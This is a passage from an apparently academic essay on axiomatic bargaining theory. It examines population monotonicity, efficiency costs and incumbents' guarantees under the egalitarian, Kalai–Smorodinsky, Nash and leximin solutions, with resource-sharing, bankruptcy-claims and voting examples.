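The egalitarian solution has a characterization without independence, the most disputed axiom on the list. *Population Monotonicity, Weak Stability, and the Egalitarian solution* (1989) replaces independence with weak stability, a weaker form of consistency. When some parties leave with their shares, weak stability allows those who remain to gain but not to lose.

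The egalitarian solution satisfies this condition. If everyone had utility t before, the remaining parties can still have t each, so their highest equal utility is at least t. In the earlier example where the solution violated consistency, both remaining parties gained. The condition allows renegotiation but ensures that it benefits everyone in the subgroup.

Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a remaining party can lose from renegotiation, as party 1 did when party 3 left the division of three units. Someone who doubts independence can therefore still prefer the egalitarian solution, on the grounds that no remaining party should lose when others leave with their shares.

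### What has to be comparable

Both egalitarian theorems require comparing utilities across parties. The comparison is built into the monotone path. Before anyone knows what is feasible, the path fixes which utility for party 2 goes with each utility for party 1. If party 1's unit of utility changes and the path does not, the outcome changes.

The only monotone path solutions that avoid this problem follow a single party's axis. They rank the parties and give the highest-ranked party present its ideal utility and everyone else zero. Such a dictatorship satisfies scale invariance, independence, population monotonicity, weak Pareto-optimality and continuity. An impartial rule that satisfies independence and population monotonicity needs utilities measured in comparable units.

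Samet and Kalai (1985), in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, reached a similar conclusion for games in which every coalition has its own feasible set. They defined egalitarian solutions as those that compensate parties equally for cooperating, measured in utilities that are comparable across parties. Given some weak axioms, these are the only monotonic solutions.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution takes its standard of comparison from the feasible set. *Rational Bargaining* calls the ideal point an anchor that relates different parties' utilities.

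A solution that uses each party's best case can still need comparable units, because the units cancel only in ratios to the ideal. The equal loss solution, which *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) credits to a 1988 paper by Chun, selects an outcome at which every party is the same amount below its ideal. In the three-unit problem this gives (2.5, 0.5), half a unit below the ideals of 3 and 1, but it would give a different division if party 1 measured its utility in another unit. An arrival can also leave a party worse off than under disagreement. If a third party joins who can use all three units, equal losses would put party 2 at −1/3.

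### Arguments for measuring against the best case

The usual argument for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is that nobody knows how to compare utilities. Nakamura (2025), in *Social Choice Rules with Responsibility for Individual Skills*, gives an argument that works even when utilities are comparable. Suppose Ann and Bob divide one unit of capital, and each uses their share to produce goods for themselves. A unit of capital yields 3 units of goods in Ann's hands and 1 in Bob's. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution splits the capital equally, so Ann consumes 1.5 and Bob 0.5. The egalitarian solution gives Bob three quarters of the capital, so each consumes 0.75.

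Nakamura thinks the right division depends on why Ann is more productive. If the cause is innate talent or her parents' income, Bob should receive extra capital to compensate. If the two had similar talents and the same opportunities, Bob has presumably made less effort, and the division should reflect that. On this view, scale invariance rewards effort, because when a party's effort multiplies what it can achieve by some factor, the rule multiplies its utility by the same factor.

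This argument is good within the limits Nakamura states. But a high ideal utility can also reflect luck or a privileged position, and the feasible set does not distinguish these from effort. If Bob's low productivity comes from a disability, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution still gives him a third of Ann's consumption, and the argument from responsibility no longer justifies the difference.

Outcomes that nobody would seriously propose can also affect the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution through the ideal point. In the feasible set with corners (0, 0), (4, 0), (3, 3) and (0, 4), all three solutions select (3, 3). Suppose a new option moves the corner (4, 0) to (5, 0), which raises party 1's best case but leaves party 2 with nothing. The Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome moves to about (3.26, 2.61), while the Nash and egalitarian outcomes stay at (3, 3). Party 2 loses about 0.39 because of an option it would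 never accept, so party 1 has an incentive to invent such options.

A defender can reply that the new option has strengthened party 1's position. Nakamura reports a corresponding criticism of independence, that it requires the choice to stay the same even when bargaining power shifts considerably. His version applies only if all parties have equal ideals both before and after the removal. *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining* describes a wider group of reformulations that keep the choice fixed only when the change is balanced in some sense. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies independence as long as the removal doesn't change the ideal point. The dispute is therefore about whether a party's best case is relevant to what it should get.

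### Arguments for equal utilities

Suppose the parties' utilities measure the same thing, such as years of healthy life, and a treatment in short supply could give one patient up to 30 years and another up to 3. If each patient receives the same fraction of their ideal, the first could gain 15 years and the second 1.5. The second patient's smaller potential gain seems a poor reason to give them less.

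The opposite worry is that equalizing utilities can give almost everything to someone who benefits very little. If Bob produces a hundredth of a unit of goods from a unit of capital, the egalitarian solution gives him more than 99 percent of the capital. He and Ann then each consume about 0.01, while an equal split of the capital would give Ann 1.5 and Bob 0.005. Few people would defend the egalitarian division here, even if they were sure the two utilities were comparable.

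Comparisons are also seldom exact. Suppose two parties divide one unit of utility and an arbitrator can compare their units only to within a factor of two. Party 1's egalitarian share could then be anything from 1/3 to 2/3. An error of the same size in party 1's ideal utility would move the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome just as far. But the ideal utilities follow from the feasible set, which an arbitrator needs to know under either rule, whereas the relative size of the units has to come from another source. Without that source, an arbitrator cannot act on the egalitarian theorem, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the better choice for someone committed to population monotonicity.

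## The efficiency cost of the axiom

Thomson's two theorems require only weak Pareto-optimality, and the solutions they single out can leave usable resources unused. When parties 1 and 2 divide one unit and party 3 has a unit of its own, both solutions give party 3 only half of its unit. No population monotonic rule can avoid such waste if it also treats parties in symmetric positions equally.

### Four parties and two constraints

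Consider again the computer cluster with one unit of processors and one unit of memory. Party 1 needs only processors, party 2 needs both in equal amounts, and parties 3 and 4 need only memory. The feasible set contains all nonnegative utilities with

x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₂ + x₃ + x₄ ≤ 1.

Suppose a rule is Pareto-optimal, symmetric and population monotonic. If only parties 1 and 2 are present, they divide one unit in a symmetric problem, so each gets 1/2. If only parties 2, 3 and 4 are present, they also divide one unit, so each gets 1/3.

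When all four parties are present, setting x₃ and x₄ to zero gives the first problem and setting x₁ to zero gives the second, so the axiom applies to both comparisons. Party 1 can therefore have at most 1/2 and party 2 at most 1/3. Together they use at most 5/6 of the processors, and party 1 could use the remaining sixth without taking anything from anyone. The outcome is therefore not Pareto-optimal, so no such rule exists.

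The Kalai–Smorodinsky theorem already implied that full Pareto-optimality is incompatible with its other axioms. The four-party argument does not use scale invariance, continuity or independence of irrelevant alternatives, so dropping any of these would not remove the conflict.

A slightly less tidy example needs only three parties. Let x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, x₂ + x₃ ≤ 0.8 and x₁ ≤ 0.8. Parties 1 and 2 alone face a symmetric problem and get 0.5 each, while parties 2 and 3 alone get 0.4 each. When all three are present, population monotonicity therefore limits party 1 to 0.5 and party 2 to 0.4, even though party 1 could then get at least 0.6. Two parties are too few for this conflict, because under an efficient rule a party on its own already gets its ideal utility and cannot gain from an arrival.

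Roth's impossibility theorem is closely related, but it concerns growth in the feasible set rather than in the group. In the three-party case of his example, the parties can obtain only lotteries over disagreement, (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1). The only feasible outcome with equal utilities is disagreement, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions leave everyone with nothing. Comprehensiveness, which allows parties to throw utility away, rules out this extreme case.

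Lensberg (1985), in *Stability, Collective Choice and Separable Welfare*, observes that a consistent rule must be fully Pareto-optimal if it gives a lone party the most it can get. Suppose party 1 could gain at nobody's expense. If the others left with their shares, party 1 would be alone and would get more than before, which consistency forbids. This result and the four-party example together imply that no symmetric rule that gives a lone party the most it can get is both consistent and population monotonic. The earlier proof of that conflict needed scale invariance and continuity.

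### How the solutions divide the cluster

Every party's ideal utility in the four-party problem is 1, so the egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions coincide, and so do their lexicographic extensions.

| Solution | Party 1 | Party 2 | Parties 3 and 4 | Idle processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 each | 1/3 |
| Leximin and lexicographic Kalai–Smorodinsky | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 each | 0 |
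| Nash | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 each | 0 |

Under leximin and the lexicographic Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, party 1's utility rises from 1/2 to 2/3 when parties 3 and 4 arrive, as it did earlier under the multi-round version of Dominant Resource Fairness. Both rules therefore violate population monotonicity. Neither rule could use all the processors without violating the axiom, because party 2 gives up a sixth of them and only party 1 can use that sixth.

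The Nash solution violates the axiom in two ways here. Party 1 gains 1/4 when parties 3 and 4 join, and parties 3 and 4 each gain 1/24 when party 1 joins a group that already contains party 2.

The lexicographic rule also violates the axiom in Goel and Krishnaswamy's three-party problem, where it selects (0.6, 0.6, 0.7). Each of the other options gives one party a utility of 1 and the others 0. If utility is disposable and party 2 is absent, parties 1 and 3 can have (0.6, 0.7) or a lottery between that and (1, 0), and the rule gives them 7/11 each, about 0.64. When party 2 arrives, party 1 falls to 0.6 and party 3 rises to 0.7.

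Other axioms characterize both lexicographic rules. Imai showed that the lexicographic Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the only one that satisfies efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance, a restricted form of individual monotonicity, and independence of irrelevant alternatives whose removal leaves the ideal point unchanged. Driesen (2016), in *Truncated Leximin solutions*, cites a theorem of Thomson and Lensberg that leximin is the only rule that is Pareto-optimal, anonymous, individually monotonic and consistent. Giving up population monotonicity for efficiency therefore does not require adopting the Nash solution.

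Driesen also drops Pareto-optimality from leximin's list of axioms. The remaining axioms allow only rules that cap everyone's leximin utility at some fixed level. These rules still violate population monotonicity unless the cap is zero, in which case nobody gets anything. With any higher cap, shrinking the four-party problem enough makes the cap irrelevant, and party 1 gains as before.

### How much of the waste is due to the axiom

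The egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions leave a third of the processors idle, but the four-party argument shows only that at least a sixth must be idle. Another rule leaves only a sixth idle. It applies leximin to each group, but no party may get more than the rule gives it in any smaller group containing it. Its outcomes can be computed for single parties first, then for pairs, and so on. For the four parties, it gives (1/2, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

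The restriction makes this rule population monotonic. A party's egalitarian utility is at least as high in every smaller group, so the restriction never forces anyone below the egalitarian outcome, and the rule is therefore also weakly Pareto-optimal. If the rule compares fractions of ideal utility, it is scale invariant too and fails only the continuity axiom of the Kalai–Smorodinsky theorem, so continuity accounts for the other idle sixth.

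The efficiency loss grows as more parties compete for memory. If nine parties who need only memory join parties 1 and 2, any symmetric and population monotonic rule that is efficient for the smaller groups gives party 2 at most 1/10 and party 1 at most 1/2, so at least 40 percent of the processors stay idle. The egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give party 1 only 1/10 and leave 80 percent idle.

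### Boundaries without flat parts

Party 1 can gain without any other party losing in these examples because part of the feasible set's boundary runs parallel to party 1's axis. If no party at the boundary can gain without another party losing, weak and full Pareto-optimality coincide. Driesen points out that the egalitarian solution then coincides with leximin. On such sets, the egalitarian solution is Pareto-optimal, symmetric and population monotonic, so the contradiction disappears. A result in *Population Monotonicity, Weak Stability, and the Egalitarian solution* implies that it is also consistent on these sets.

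This reply has some force for the cluster, since few real jobs need no memory at all. Suppose that parties 1, 3 and 4 each need a hundredth as much of their minor resource as of their main one. The constraints become

x₁ + x₂ + 0.01(x₃ + x₄) ≤ 1 and 0.01x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ ≤ 1.

The egalitarian, Kalai–Smorodinsky and leximin solutions all give everyone about 0.332. This outcome is fully Pareto-optimal, because the memory is exhausted and party 1 needs some of it to use more processors. Yet party 1 could have 0.662 if each of the others gave up about 0.001, a gain of a hundred times their combined loss. This ratio grows without limit as the memory requirement shrinks.

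A third of the processors are still idle, and the outcome counts as efficient only because using them would take a trace of memory from the others. Anyone troubled by the original waste should be nearly as troubled by this. Switching to leximin does not help, since it selects the same outcome. The Nash solution gives party 1 about 0.743 and party 2 exactly 1/4, so it makes the exchange and goes further, leaving party 2 substantially worse off.

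The axiom is less restrictive than these three solutions. Parties 1 and 2 alone would still get 1/2 each, so population monotonicity would let party 1 get up to 1/2 when all four are present. It would not allow 0.662, however little the others had to give up.

### Levelling down and solidarity

Moral philosophers call it levelling down when better-off people are made worse off without benefiting anyone. A critic can object that the egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions level down, because parties 2, 3 and 4 get 1/3 whether party 1 gets 1/3 or 2/3. A narrower form of this objection applies to every symmetric and population monotonic rule that is efficient for pairs and trios, since they all give party 1 at most 1/2.

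Driesen describes leximin as combining Pareto-optimality with John Rawls's principle that inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the less advantaged. Read strictly, that principle would rule out party 1's extra third, which benefits nobody else, but leximin allows it because the extra third harms nobody.

The defence of the axiom starts from solidarity. Party 2 makes room for parties 3 and 4, while under leximin party 1 contributes nothing and takes the processors party 2 had to release. Party 2 can reasonably resent this, but resentment is a weak reason to keep processors idle when party 2 cannot use them and its utility would be the same either way. Solidarity is a better reason to let party 1 use them and pay party 2 in return. If such payments are possible, they belong in the feasible set, and party 1's gain can then be shared.

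A stronger defence of the axiom is that it protects against self-interested recruiting. Under leximin, party 1 gains 1/6 by recruiting parties 3 and 4, and party 2 loses the same amount. Where incumbents decide who joins, a population monotonic rule may therefore prevent the arrivals that would lead to waste, so the axiom may seldom cause inefficiency. This justifies holding party 1 to the 1/2 it had before, but not cutting its share to 1/3, which gives it a reason to keep newcomers out. If nobody controls who arrives, the idle processors are simply a loss.

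The rule also has to be enforceable. Once the division is announced, party 1 can ask for the idle processors, and the others lose nothing by agreeing. If the arbitrator allows this, party 1 ends up with 2/3, as under leximin, and the outcome violates the axiom. To prevent this, the arbitrator must forbid an agreement that no party objects to. Driesen notes that negotiations without an arbitrator can end inefficiently because of delay or because the parties don't know one another's utilities. These problems are a reason not to expect Pareto-optimality from bargainers, but they give an arbitrator who can see the idle processors no reason to leave them unused.

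Another objection is that the smaller groups used for comparison may never have existed. If all four parties arrive together, party 1 has not gained from anyone's arrival, yet the axiom still allows it no more than it would have received with party 2 alone. The axiom conflicts with efficiency because the rule must satisfy every such comparison at once, whatever the actual order of arrival.

A procedure that takes account of the order in which parties arrive can avoid the conflict. If parties 1 and 2 come first, the division (1/2, 1/2, 1/4, 1/4) uses everything and neither incumbent gains. If parties 2, 3 and 4 come first, (2/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3) does the same. For any feasible set, the procedure starts from an efficient division among the incumbents, leaves their utilities unchanged, and divides what remains efficiently among the newcomers. No party can then gain unless another loses.

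Newcomers lose their equal standing under this procedure. In the first case, parties 3 and 4 get half as much as party 2 from memory to which all three have the same claim. If two incumbents have already divided a single good, a newcomer gets nothing. A seniority rule satisfies the inequality in population monotonicity by not accommodating newcomers, although the axiom was meant to spread the burden of accommodating them.

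## How much an arrival can cost or give an incumbent

A seniority rule protects incumbents completely, but a rule that gives newcomers equal standing must let incumbents lose something. Population monotonicity does not limit these losses, so a rule can satisfy it and still leave an incumbent with almost nothing after one arrival.

Thomson and Lensberg (1983), in *Guarantee structures for problems of fair division*, introduced a measure of how well a rule protects incumbents when newcomers arrive. The measure uses the ratio of an incumbent's new utility to its old utility. For p incumbents and m newcomers, a rule's guarantee is the largest number that this ratio never falls below in any problem where the incumbents' opportunities stay the same. A guarantee of one third means that an incumbent keeps at least a third of what it had, whoever the newcomers are. The units of utility cancel because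 the ratio compares each incumbent only with itself.

### The highest possible guarantee

No anonymous and weakly Pareto-optimal rule can guarantee an incumbent more than 1/(m + 1) of its earlier utility when m newcomers arrive. Suppose each of the p incumbents has a separate unit that nobody else wants. Weak Pareto-optimality and anonymity then give each incumbent its full unit. Now suppose m newcomers arrive who can use only party 1's unit. Anonymity requires party 1 and the newcomers to have equal utilities, and these add up to at most 1, so party 1 keeps at most 1/(m + 1).

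The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution reaches this limit. Scale all utilities so that every party's ideal is 1, and suppose that each incumbent had λ before the arrival. The larger group can still choose the old outcome, with nothing for the newcomers. It can also give any one newcomer 1 and everyone else nothing. Consider a lottery over these m + 1 outcomes in which each newcomer's best outcome is λ times as likely as the old outcome. Every party then expects

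λ / (1 + mλ).

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution selects the highest feasible outcome at which everyone gets the same fraction of their ideal utility, so it gives everyone at least this much. Each incumbent therefore keeps at least 1/(1 + mλ) of its earlier utility. Since λ is at most 1, this fraction is never below 1/(m + 1).

The formula also shows that incumbents who were closer to their ideals can lose a larger share of their utility. If ten parties share a single good equally, λ is 1/10, and each loses at most an eleventh of its utility when one newcomer arrives. If each of the ten has its own unit of the good, λ is 1 and the loss can be half.

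*Wary of the worst* (Harless, 2017) reports Thomson and Lensberg's general result that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution maximizes guarantees among anonymous, weakly Pareto-optimal rules.

### Why the egalitarian solution guarantees nothing

Suppose two parties divide one unit of utility, and a third joins who doesn't compete with them but can get at most 0.01. The egalitarian solution gives the incumbents 1/2 each before the arrival and gives all three parties 0.01 after it, so the incumbents keep 2 percent of what they had. Lowering the newcomer's maximum further would leave them with even less, so the guarantee is zero. Population monotonicity allows this, even though the newcomer takes nothing from the incumbents and nearly all the utility they lose goes unused.

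Leximin avoids this loss, because the incumbents keep 1/2 each while the newcomer gets 0.01. But leximin also has a guarantee of zero. Suppose the newcomer does compete for the unit and needs a hundred times as much of it as the others for the same utility, so that x₁ + x₂ + 100x₃ ≤ 1. Leximin and the egalitarian solution both give everyone 1/102. The whole unit is used, but 98 percent of it goes to the newcomer.

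An egalitarian can defend the second outcome more easily than the first, because the incumbents' loss at least helps the newcomer. The division of capital between Ann and Bob raises the same dispute about whether that help justifies taking almost everything from the incumbents.

Both examples depend on a newcomer whose best case is worse than the incumbents' current position. Suppose instead that every newcomer could reach at least t on its own, where t is the amount each incumbent had. An equal lottery over the old outcome and m outcomes that each give one newcomer t would give everyone t/(m + 1). Under this restriction, the egalitarian solution has the same guarantee as Kalai–Smorodinsky. The restriction may be reasonable when the newcomers resemble the incumbents, but the egalitarian theorem does not include it.

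### The limits under the Nash solution

Under the Nash solution, an arrival can make an incumbent lose or gain, and both effects have exact limits. These limits hold because the parties' percentage changes in utility cannot add up to more than zero in any feasible move away from a Nash outcome. If they did, a small step in the same direction would raise the product of utilities, and convexity makes that step feasible.

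Let rᵢ be incumbent i's new utility divided by its old one.

1. With the newcomers at zero, the incumbents could have moved from the old outcome to the new one before anyone arrived. Their percentage changes for this move cannot add up to more than zero, so the p ratios rᵢ add up to at most p.

2. After the arrival, the larger group could move back to the old outcome. Each newcomer would lose 100 percent, and each incumbent's utility would be multiplied by 1/rᵢ. Again the changes cannot add up to more than zero, so the p inverse ratios 1/rᵢ add up to at most p + m.

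To find the most extreme ratio for one incumbent, let all the other incumbents have the same ratio as one another. This keeps the sum of their inverse ratios as small as possible and leaves the most room for the one incumbent. The two conditions then reduce to a quadratic inequality in s, that incumbent's old utility divided by its new one:

s² − (m + 2)s + 1 + m/p ≤ 0.

So s must lie between the two values

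[(m + 2) ± √(m² + 4m(1 − 1/p))] / 2.

The inverse of the larger value is the smallest fraction of its utility that an incumbent can keep, and the inverse of the smaller value is the largest multiple its utility can reach. For two incumbents and one newcomer, the values are about 2.37 and 0.63, so an incumbent keeps at least 42 percent of its utility and can gain at most 58 percent. In the earlier example with two constraints, party 1 gained a third.

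A single problem reaches both limits. Suppose the constraints are

x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 and 2.37x₁ + 0.63x₂ + x₃ ≤ 3.

The incumbents need the first resource equally, but party 1 needs nearly four times as much of the second as party 2 does, and the newcomer needs only the second. Under the Nash solution, the incumbents get (1, 1) before the newcomer arrives, and the three parties get about (0.42, 1.58, 1) afterward. The arrival makes the second resource scarcer, which hurts party 1, its heaviest user, and party 2 takes the part of the first resource that party 1 can no longer use. In the same problem, both incumbents keep about 67 percent of their utility under Kalai–Smorodinsky and 75 percent under the egalitarian solution.

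The table gives the limits for other group sizes.

| Incumbents | Newcomers | Least an incumbent keeps, Kalai–Smorodinsky | Least an incumbent keeps, Nash | Largest gain, Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% | none |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 42% | 1.58 times |
| 2 | 2 | 33% | 29% | 1.71 times |
| 2 | 10 | 9.1% | 8.7% | 1.91 times |
| 10 | 1 | 50% | 39% | 2.34 times |
| 10 | 2 | 33% | 27% | 3.06 times |
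| 10 | 10 | 9.1% | 8.5% | 5.92 times |

The Nash guarantee is slightly lower than the Kalai–Smorodinsky guarantee whenever there are at least two incumbents. It always exceeds 1/(m + 2), because the square root in the formula is smaller than m + 2, so the Nash solution protects an incumbent better against m newcomers than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does against m + 1. Someone who cares only about limiting losses would therefore rank the Nash solution, which violates population monotonicity, far above the egalitarian solution, which satisfies it.

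As the number of newcomers grows, the highest utility an incumbent can reach approaches p times its earlier utility. The incumbents' ratios of new to earlier utility cannot add up to more than p, so an incumbent near this limit leaves the others with almost nothing. With only one newcomer, an incumbent's new utility stays below 2.62 times its earlier utility, however many incumbents there are.

Thomson (1987), in *Individual and collective opportunities*, compared rules by the gains that arrivals make possible for incumbents. The word "opportunities" suggests that these gains count in a rule's favour, but under population monotonicity they count against it. The first of the two conditions above gives some support for counting them against a rule. Under the Nash solution, the incumbents' percentage changes never add up to more than zero, so a party that did not know which incumbent it would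 be could not expect a percentage gain from an arrival.

### How evenly the incumbents lose

Chun and Thomson (1989), in *Bargaining solutions and relative guarantees*, compared incumbents with one another by dividing the fraction of utility that one keeps after an arrival by the fraction that another keeps. They asked how low this ratio can go. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions it is always 1, because an arrival reduces all incumbents' utilities in the same proportion.

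They also gave an expression for the Nash solution. With two incumbents, the two conditions on the ratios imply a value of

1 + m − √(m² + 2m),

which is about 0.27 for one newcomer and 0.05 for ten. The problem with outcomes (1, 1) and (0.42, 1.58, 1) is again the extreme case for one newcomer, since 0.42 is about 27 percent of 1.58.

The egalitarian solution has the best possible score on this measure and the worst possible on the first. Its incumbents always lose the same proportion of what they had, even when that proportion is 98 percent. A party choosing a rule privately, before knowing who might arrive, would probably care first about the size of its own loss and second about the others' losses. In Thomson's solidarity argument, the comparison between incumbents comes first.

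### Protecting the group

The group guarantee is the smallest value that the average of all the incumbents' ratios can take. *Collective guarantee structures* (Thomson, 1983) studied this measure for bargaining. According to Harless, the Nash solution maximizes it among anonymous and weakly Pareto-optimal rules.

The reason is short. Under the Nash solution, the inverse ratios 1/rᵢ add up to at most p + m, so their average is at most (p + m)/p. The average of a list of positive numbers is at least the inverse of the average of their inverses, so the ratios themselves average at least

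p / (p + m).

No anonymous and weakly Pareto-optimal rule can improve on this. If p parties divide one unit and m identical parties join them, each original party's share must fall from 1/p to 1/(p + m).

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution reduces every incumbent's utility in the same proportion, so its group guarantee equals its individual guarantee, 1/(m + 1). With ten incumbents and one newcomer, the group guarantee is 50 percent, compared with 91 percent for the Nash solution. Suppose each incumbent has a separate unit and the newcomer competes only for party 1's. Under the Nash solution, party 1 falls to 1/2 and the other nine keep their full units. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, all ten fall to 1/2, and nine half-units go unused. Party 1, the worst-off incumbent under the Nash solution, still gets 1/2, so the others' losses do not help it.

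This is a strong case for the Nash solution, but the group guarantee lets one incumbent's gain offset another's loss. When the outcome moves from (1, 1) to (0.42, 1.58, 1), the incumbents' ratios average exactly 1, so there is no loss by this measure. Yet party 1 has lost more than half its utility and would be unlikely to accept party 2's gain as compensation.

### Fractions of what?

A rule can also have a high guarantee because it gives a party little to begin with. For example, when parties 1 and 2 divide one unit and party 3 has a separate unit, party 3 gets half its unit under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and all of it under the lexicographic version.

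A newcomer then joins and could have a full unit if the others got nothing. All four parties could also have 0.4 each, and the larger feasible set contains all lotteries over these options and all reductions in utility. The three incumbents could already have had 0.4 each, so their own opportunities are unchanged. Both rules now select 0.4 for everyone.

After the arrival, party 3's utility falls from 0.5 to 0.4 under Kalai–Smorodinsky and from 1 to 0.4 under the lexicographic version. It keeps 80 percent of its utility under the first rule and only 40 percent under the second. But it has no reason to prefer Kalai–Smorodinsky for its higher guarantee, because it ends with the same utility under both rules and started with more under the lexicographic version. The fraction kept is a useful measure for parties that have made plans based on what they had, since a fall from 1 to 0.4 may then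 be worse than a fall from 0.5 to 0.4. Without such plans, the level of utility matters more.

### Creditors and claims

Harless applies guarantees to claims problems, in which the parties divide a fixed sum of money that may be too small to cover all their claims. The standard example is the liquidation of a bankrupt firm. A rule must pay out the whole sum without giving any party more than its claim. The newcomers are additional creditors with valid claims.

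Suppose two incumbents claim 100 each and there is 200 to divide, so both receive full payment. A third creditor then arrives with a claim of 300.

| Rule | Each incumbent | Newcomer | Fraction an incumbent keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained equal awards: equal payments, but nobody gets more than its claim | 66.7 | 66.7 | 2/3 |
| Talmud: equal payments until everyone has half its claim, then equal losses | 50 | 100 | 1/2 |
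| Truncated proportional: in proportion to claims, each counted up to the sum available | 50 | 100 | 1/2 |
| Proportional to claims | 40 | 120 | 2/5 |
| Constrained equal losses: equal shortfalls, but nobody gets less than zero | 0 | 200 | 0 |

The highest possible guarantees are the same as for bargaining, 1/(m + 1) for individuals and p/(p + m) for groups. Here Harless proves that even rules that favour some parties over others cannot exceed them. If a rule gives an incumbent more than an equal share in a contest with m newcomers, it gives one of the newcomers less, and that newcomer would have had the poor guarantee if it had arrived first.

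The first, second and last rules in the table belong to one family. Each rule in the family makes equal payments until every claimant has received a fraction θ of its claim, and then equalizes losses. With at least two incumbents, the guarantee is the smaller of θ and 1/(m + 1) for individuals, and the smaller of θ and p/(p + m) for groups. Any θ of at least one half therefore gives individuals the best possible protection. Groups get the best possible protection only when θ = 1, which is the constrained equal awards rule, because p/(p + m) can be arbitrarily close to 1.

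Outside this family, constrained equal awards is still the only consistent rule that maximizes group guarantees and responds continuously to changes in the sum available. Maximizing individual guarantees is much less demanding, since a rule can do so by following constrained equal awards until half of all claims have been paid and then favouring any claimant.

Harless narrows the choice of rules by also protecting newcomers. Suppose an incumbent claims 100 but there is no money. A newcomer then joins with a claim of 300 and brings 300. Under constrained equal awards, the incumbent gets 100 and the newcomer gets 200, so the newcomer bears the entire shortfall, which existed before it joined. The Talmud rule gives them 50 and 250, which splits the shortfall equally. The Talmud rule is the only consistent rule that provides both the best individual guarantee and the best corresponding guarantee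 that incumbents keep bearing part of their losses. No consistent and continuous rule provides the best guarantees of both kinds for groups.

Here the Nash solution and leximin both correspond to the constrained equal awards rule, and Kalai–Smorodinsky corresponds to the truncated proportional rule. Leximin's guarantee therefore rises from zero to the best possible. A newcomer can no longer need a hundred times as much as an incumbent for the same gain, because a unit of money counts the same for everyone.

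Population monotonicity does little to distinguish between rules in this setting. According to Harless, every rule that theorists seriously consider satisfies it, including constrained equal losses, which left both incumbents in the example with nothing.

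## When newcomers share an incumbent's interests

When one decision binds everybody, a newcomer may want exactly what an incumbent wants, whereas a new creditor competes with the existing ones for money. Suppose a town must choose between policies A and B and may use a lottery that selects A with probability p and B otherwise. Party 1 wants A and party 2 wants B, so their utilities are p and 1 − p, and a symmetric and efficient rule sets p at 1/2. Party 3 then joins and also wants A. Many people would say that p should now rise, because A has two supporters and B has only one. Party 1 would then gain from the arrival, which population monotonicity forbids.

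The axiom applies because the feasible utilities satisfy x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1, as in the computer cluster where party 1 needed only processors and party 3 only memory. Party 1's gain under the Nash solution looks like fair recognition of a majority in the town, although the same gain looked like an undeserved by-product of making room for party 3 in the cluster.

### Why the split cannot move

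Any rule that starts from an even split and then gives more to the side that has grown violates the axiom. In fact, if a rule satisfies the axiom, is weakly Pareto-optimal and gives parties with the same wishes the same utility, the split cannot change at all as supporters join. Under such a rule, an A supporter's utility and a B supporter's utility add up to 1, since otherwise everyone could have more. When another supporter of A arrives, population monotonicity prevents either utility from rising. Neither can fall, because they still add up to 1. A symmetric rule therefore still splits evenly when A has a thousand supporters and B has one.

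The Nash solution chooses A with probability equal to A's share of supporters. If A has a supporters, B has b, and p is the probability of A, the product of utilities is pᵃ(1 − p)ᵇ, which is largest at p = a/(a + b). The table shows the probability of A under each rule, and also under the rule that maximizes the sum of utilities, with ties split evenly.

| Supporters of A and B | Egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky | Nash | Largest sum of utilities |
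|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 and 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 1,000 and 1 | 1/2 | 1,000/1,001 | 1 |

In the last row, an even lottery gives one person's wish the same chance of prevailing as the wish shared by a thousand others. That is hard to defend if all 1,001 people have the same amount at stake. The Nash solution gives the lone supporter of B about one chance in a thousand, and maximizing the sum gives none.

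### Who gains when parties agree

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, counts this insensitivity to numbers against the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The paper concerns agents in distant parts of the universe who cannot affect one another but might still compromise between their values. In one example, three players split a surplus of 1, and players 1 and 2 have the same utility function. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, half the surplus goes to the goal that players 1 and 2 share and half to player 3's goal. Treutlein thinks this is wrong, because players 1 and 2 would together have received two thirds if their goals had differed. Under the Nash solution, two thirds goes to the shared goal.

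This comparison adds up the shares of players 1 and 2 when their goals are distinct, but when they share a goal, each enjoys everything spent on it. With three distinct goals, each player gets 1/3. If players 1 and 2 come to share a goal, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution raises all three players to 1/2, while the Nash solution raises players 1 and 2 to 2/3 and leaves player 3 at 1/3. Players 1 and 2 therefore benefit from sharing a goal under either solution, and the dispute is about whether player 3 should benefit too.

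An axiom in work on public decisions implies that player 3 should not. *Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017) studies parties who each like or dislike every possible outcome. A rule chooses a mixture of outcomes, which can be a lottery, a timetable or a division of a budget, and a party's utility is the total share of the outcomes it likes. The paper's Decentralization axiom applies to polarized societies where, say, red parties like only red outcomes and green parties like only green ones. It allows the number of green parties to affect a red party, but not the green parties' preferences among green outcomes.

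The Nash solution satisfies Decentralization because it gives each colour a share proportional to its number of parties. The egalitarian rule, called leximin here, violates it because a lone red party facing two green ones gets 1/3 if the green parties want different outcomes and 1/2 if they want the same one. It seems odd that the red party gains when the green parties come to agree. Solidarity, however, suggests that everyone should benefit when a conflict happens to disappear.

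### Guarantees for groups

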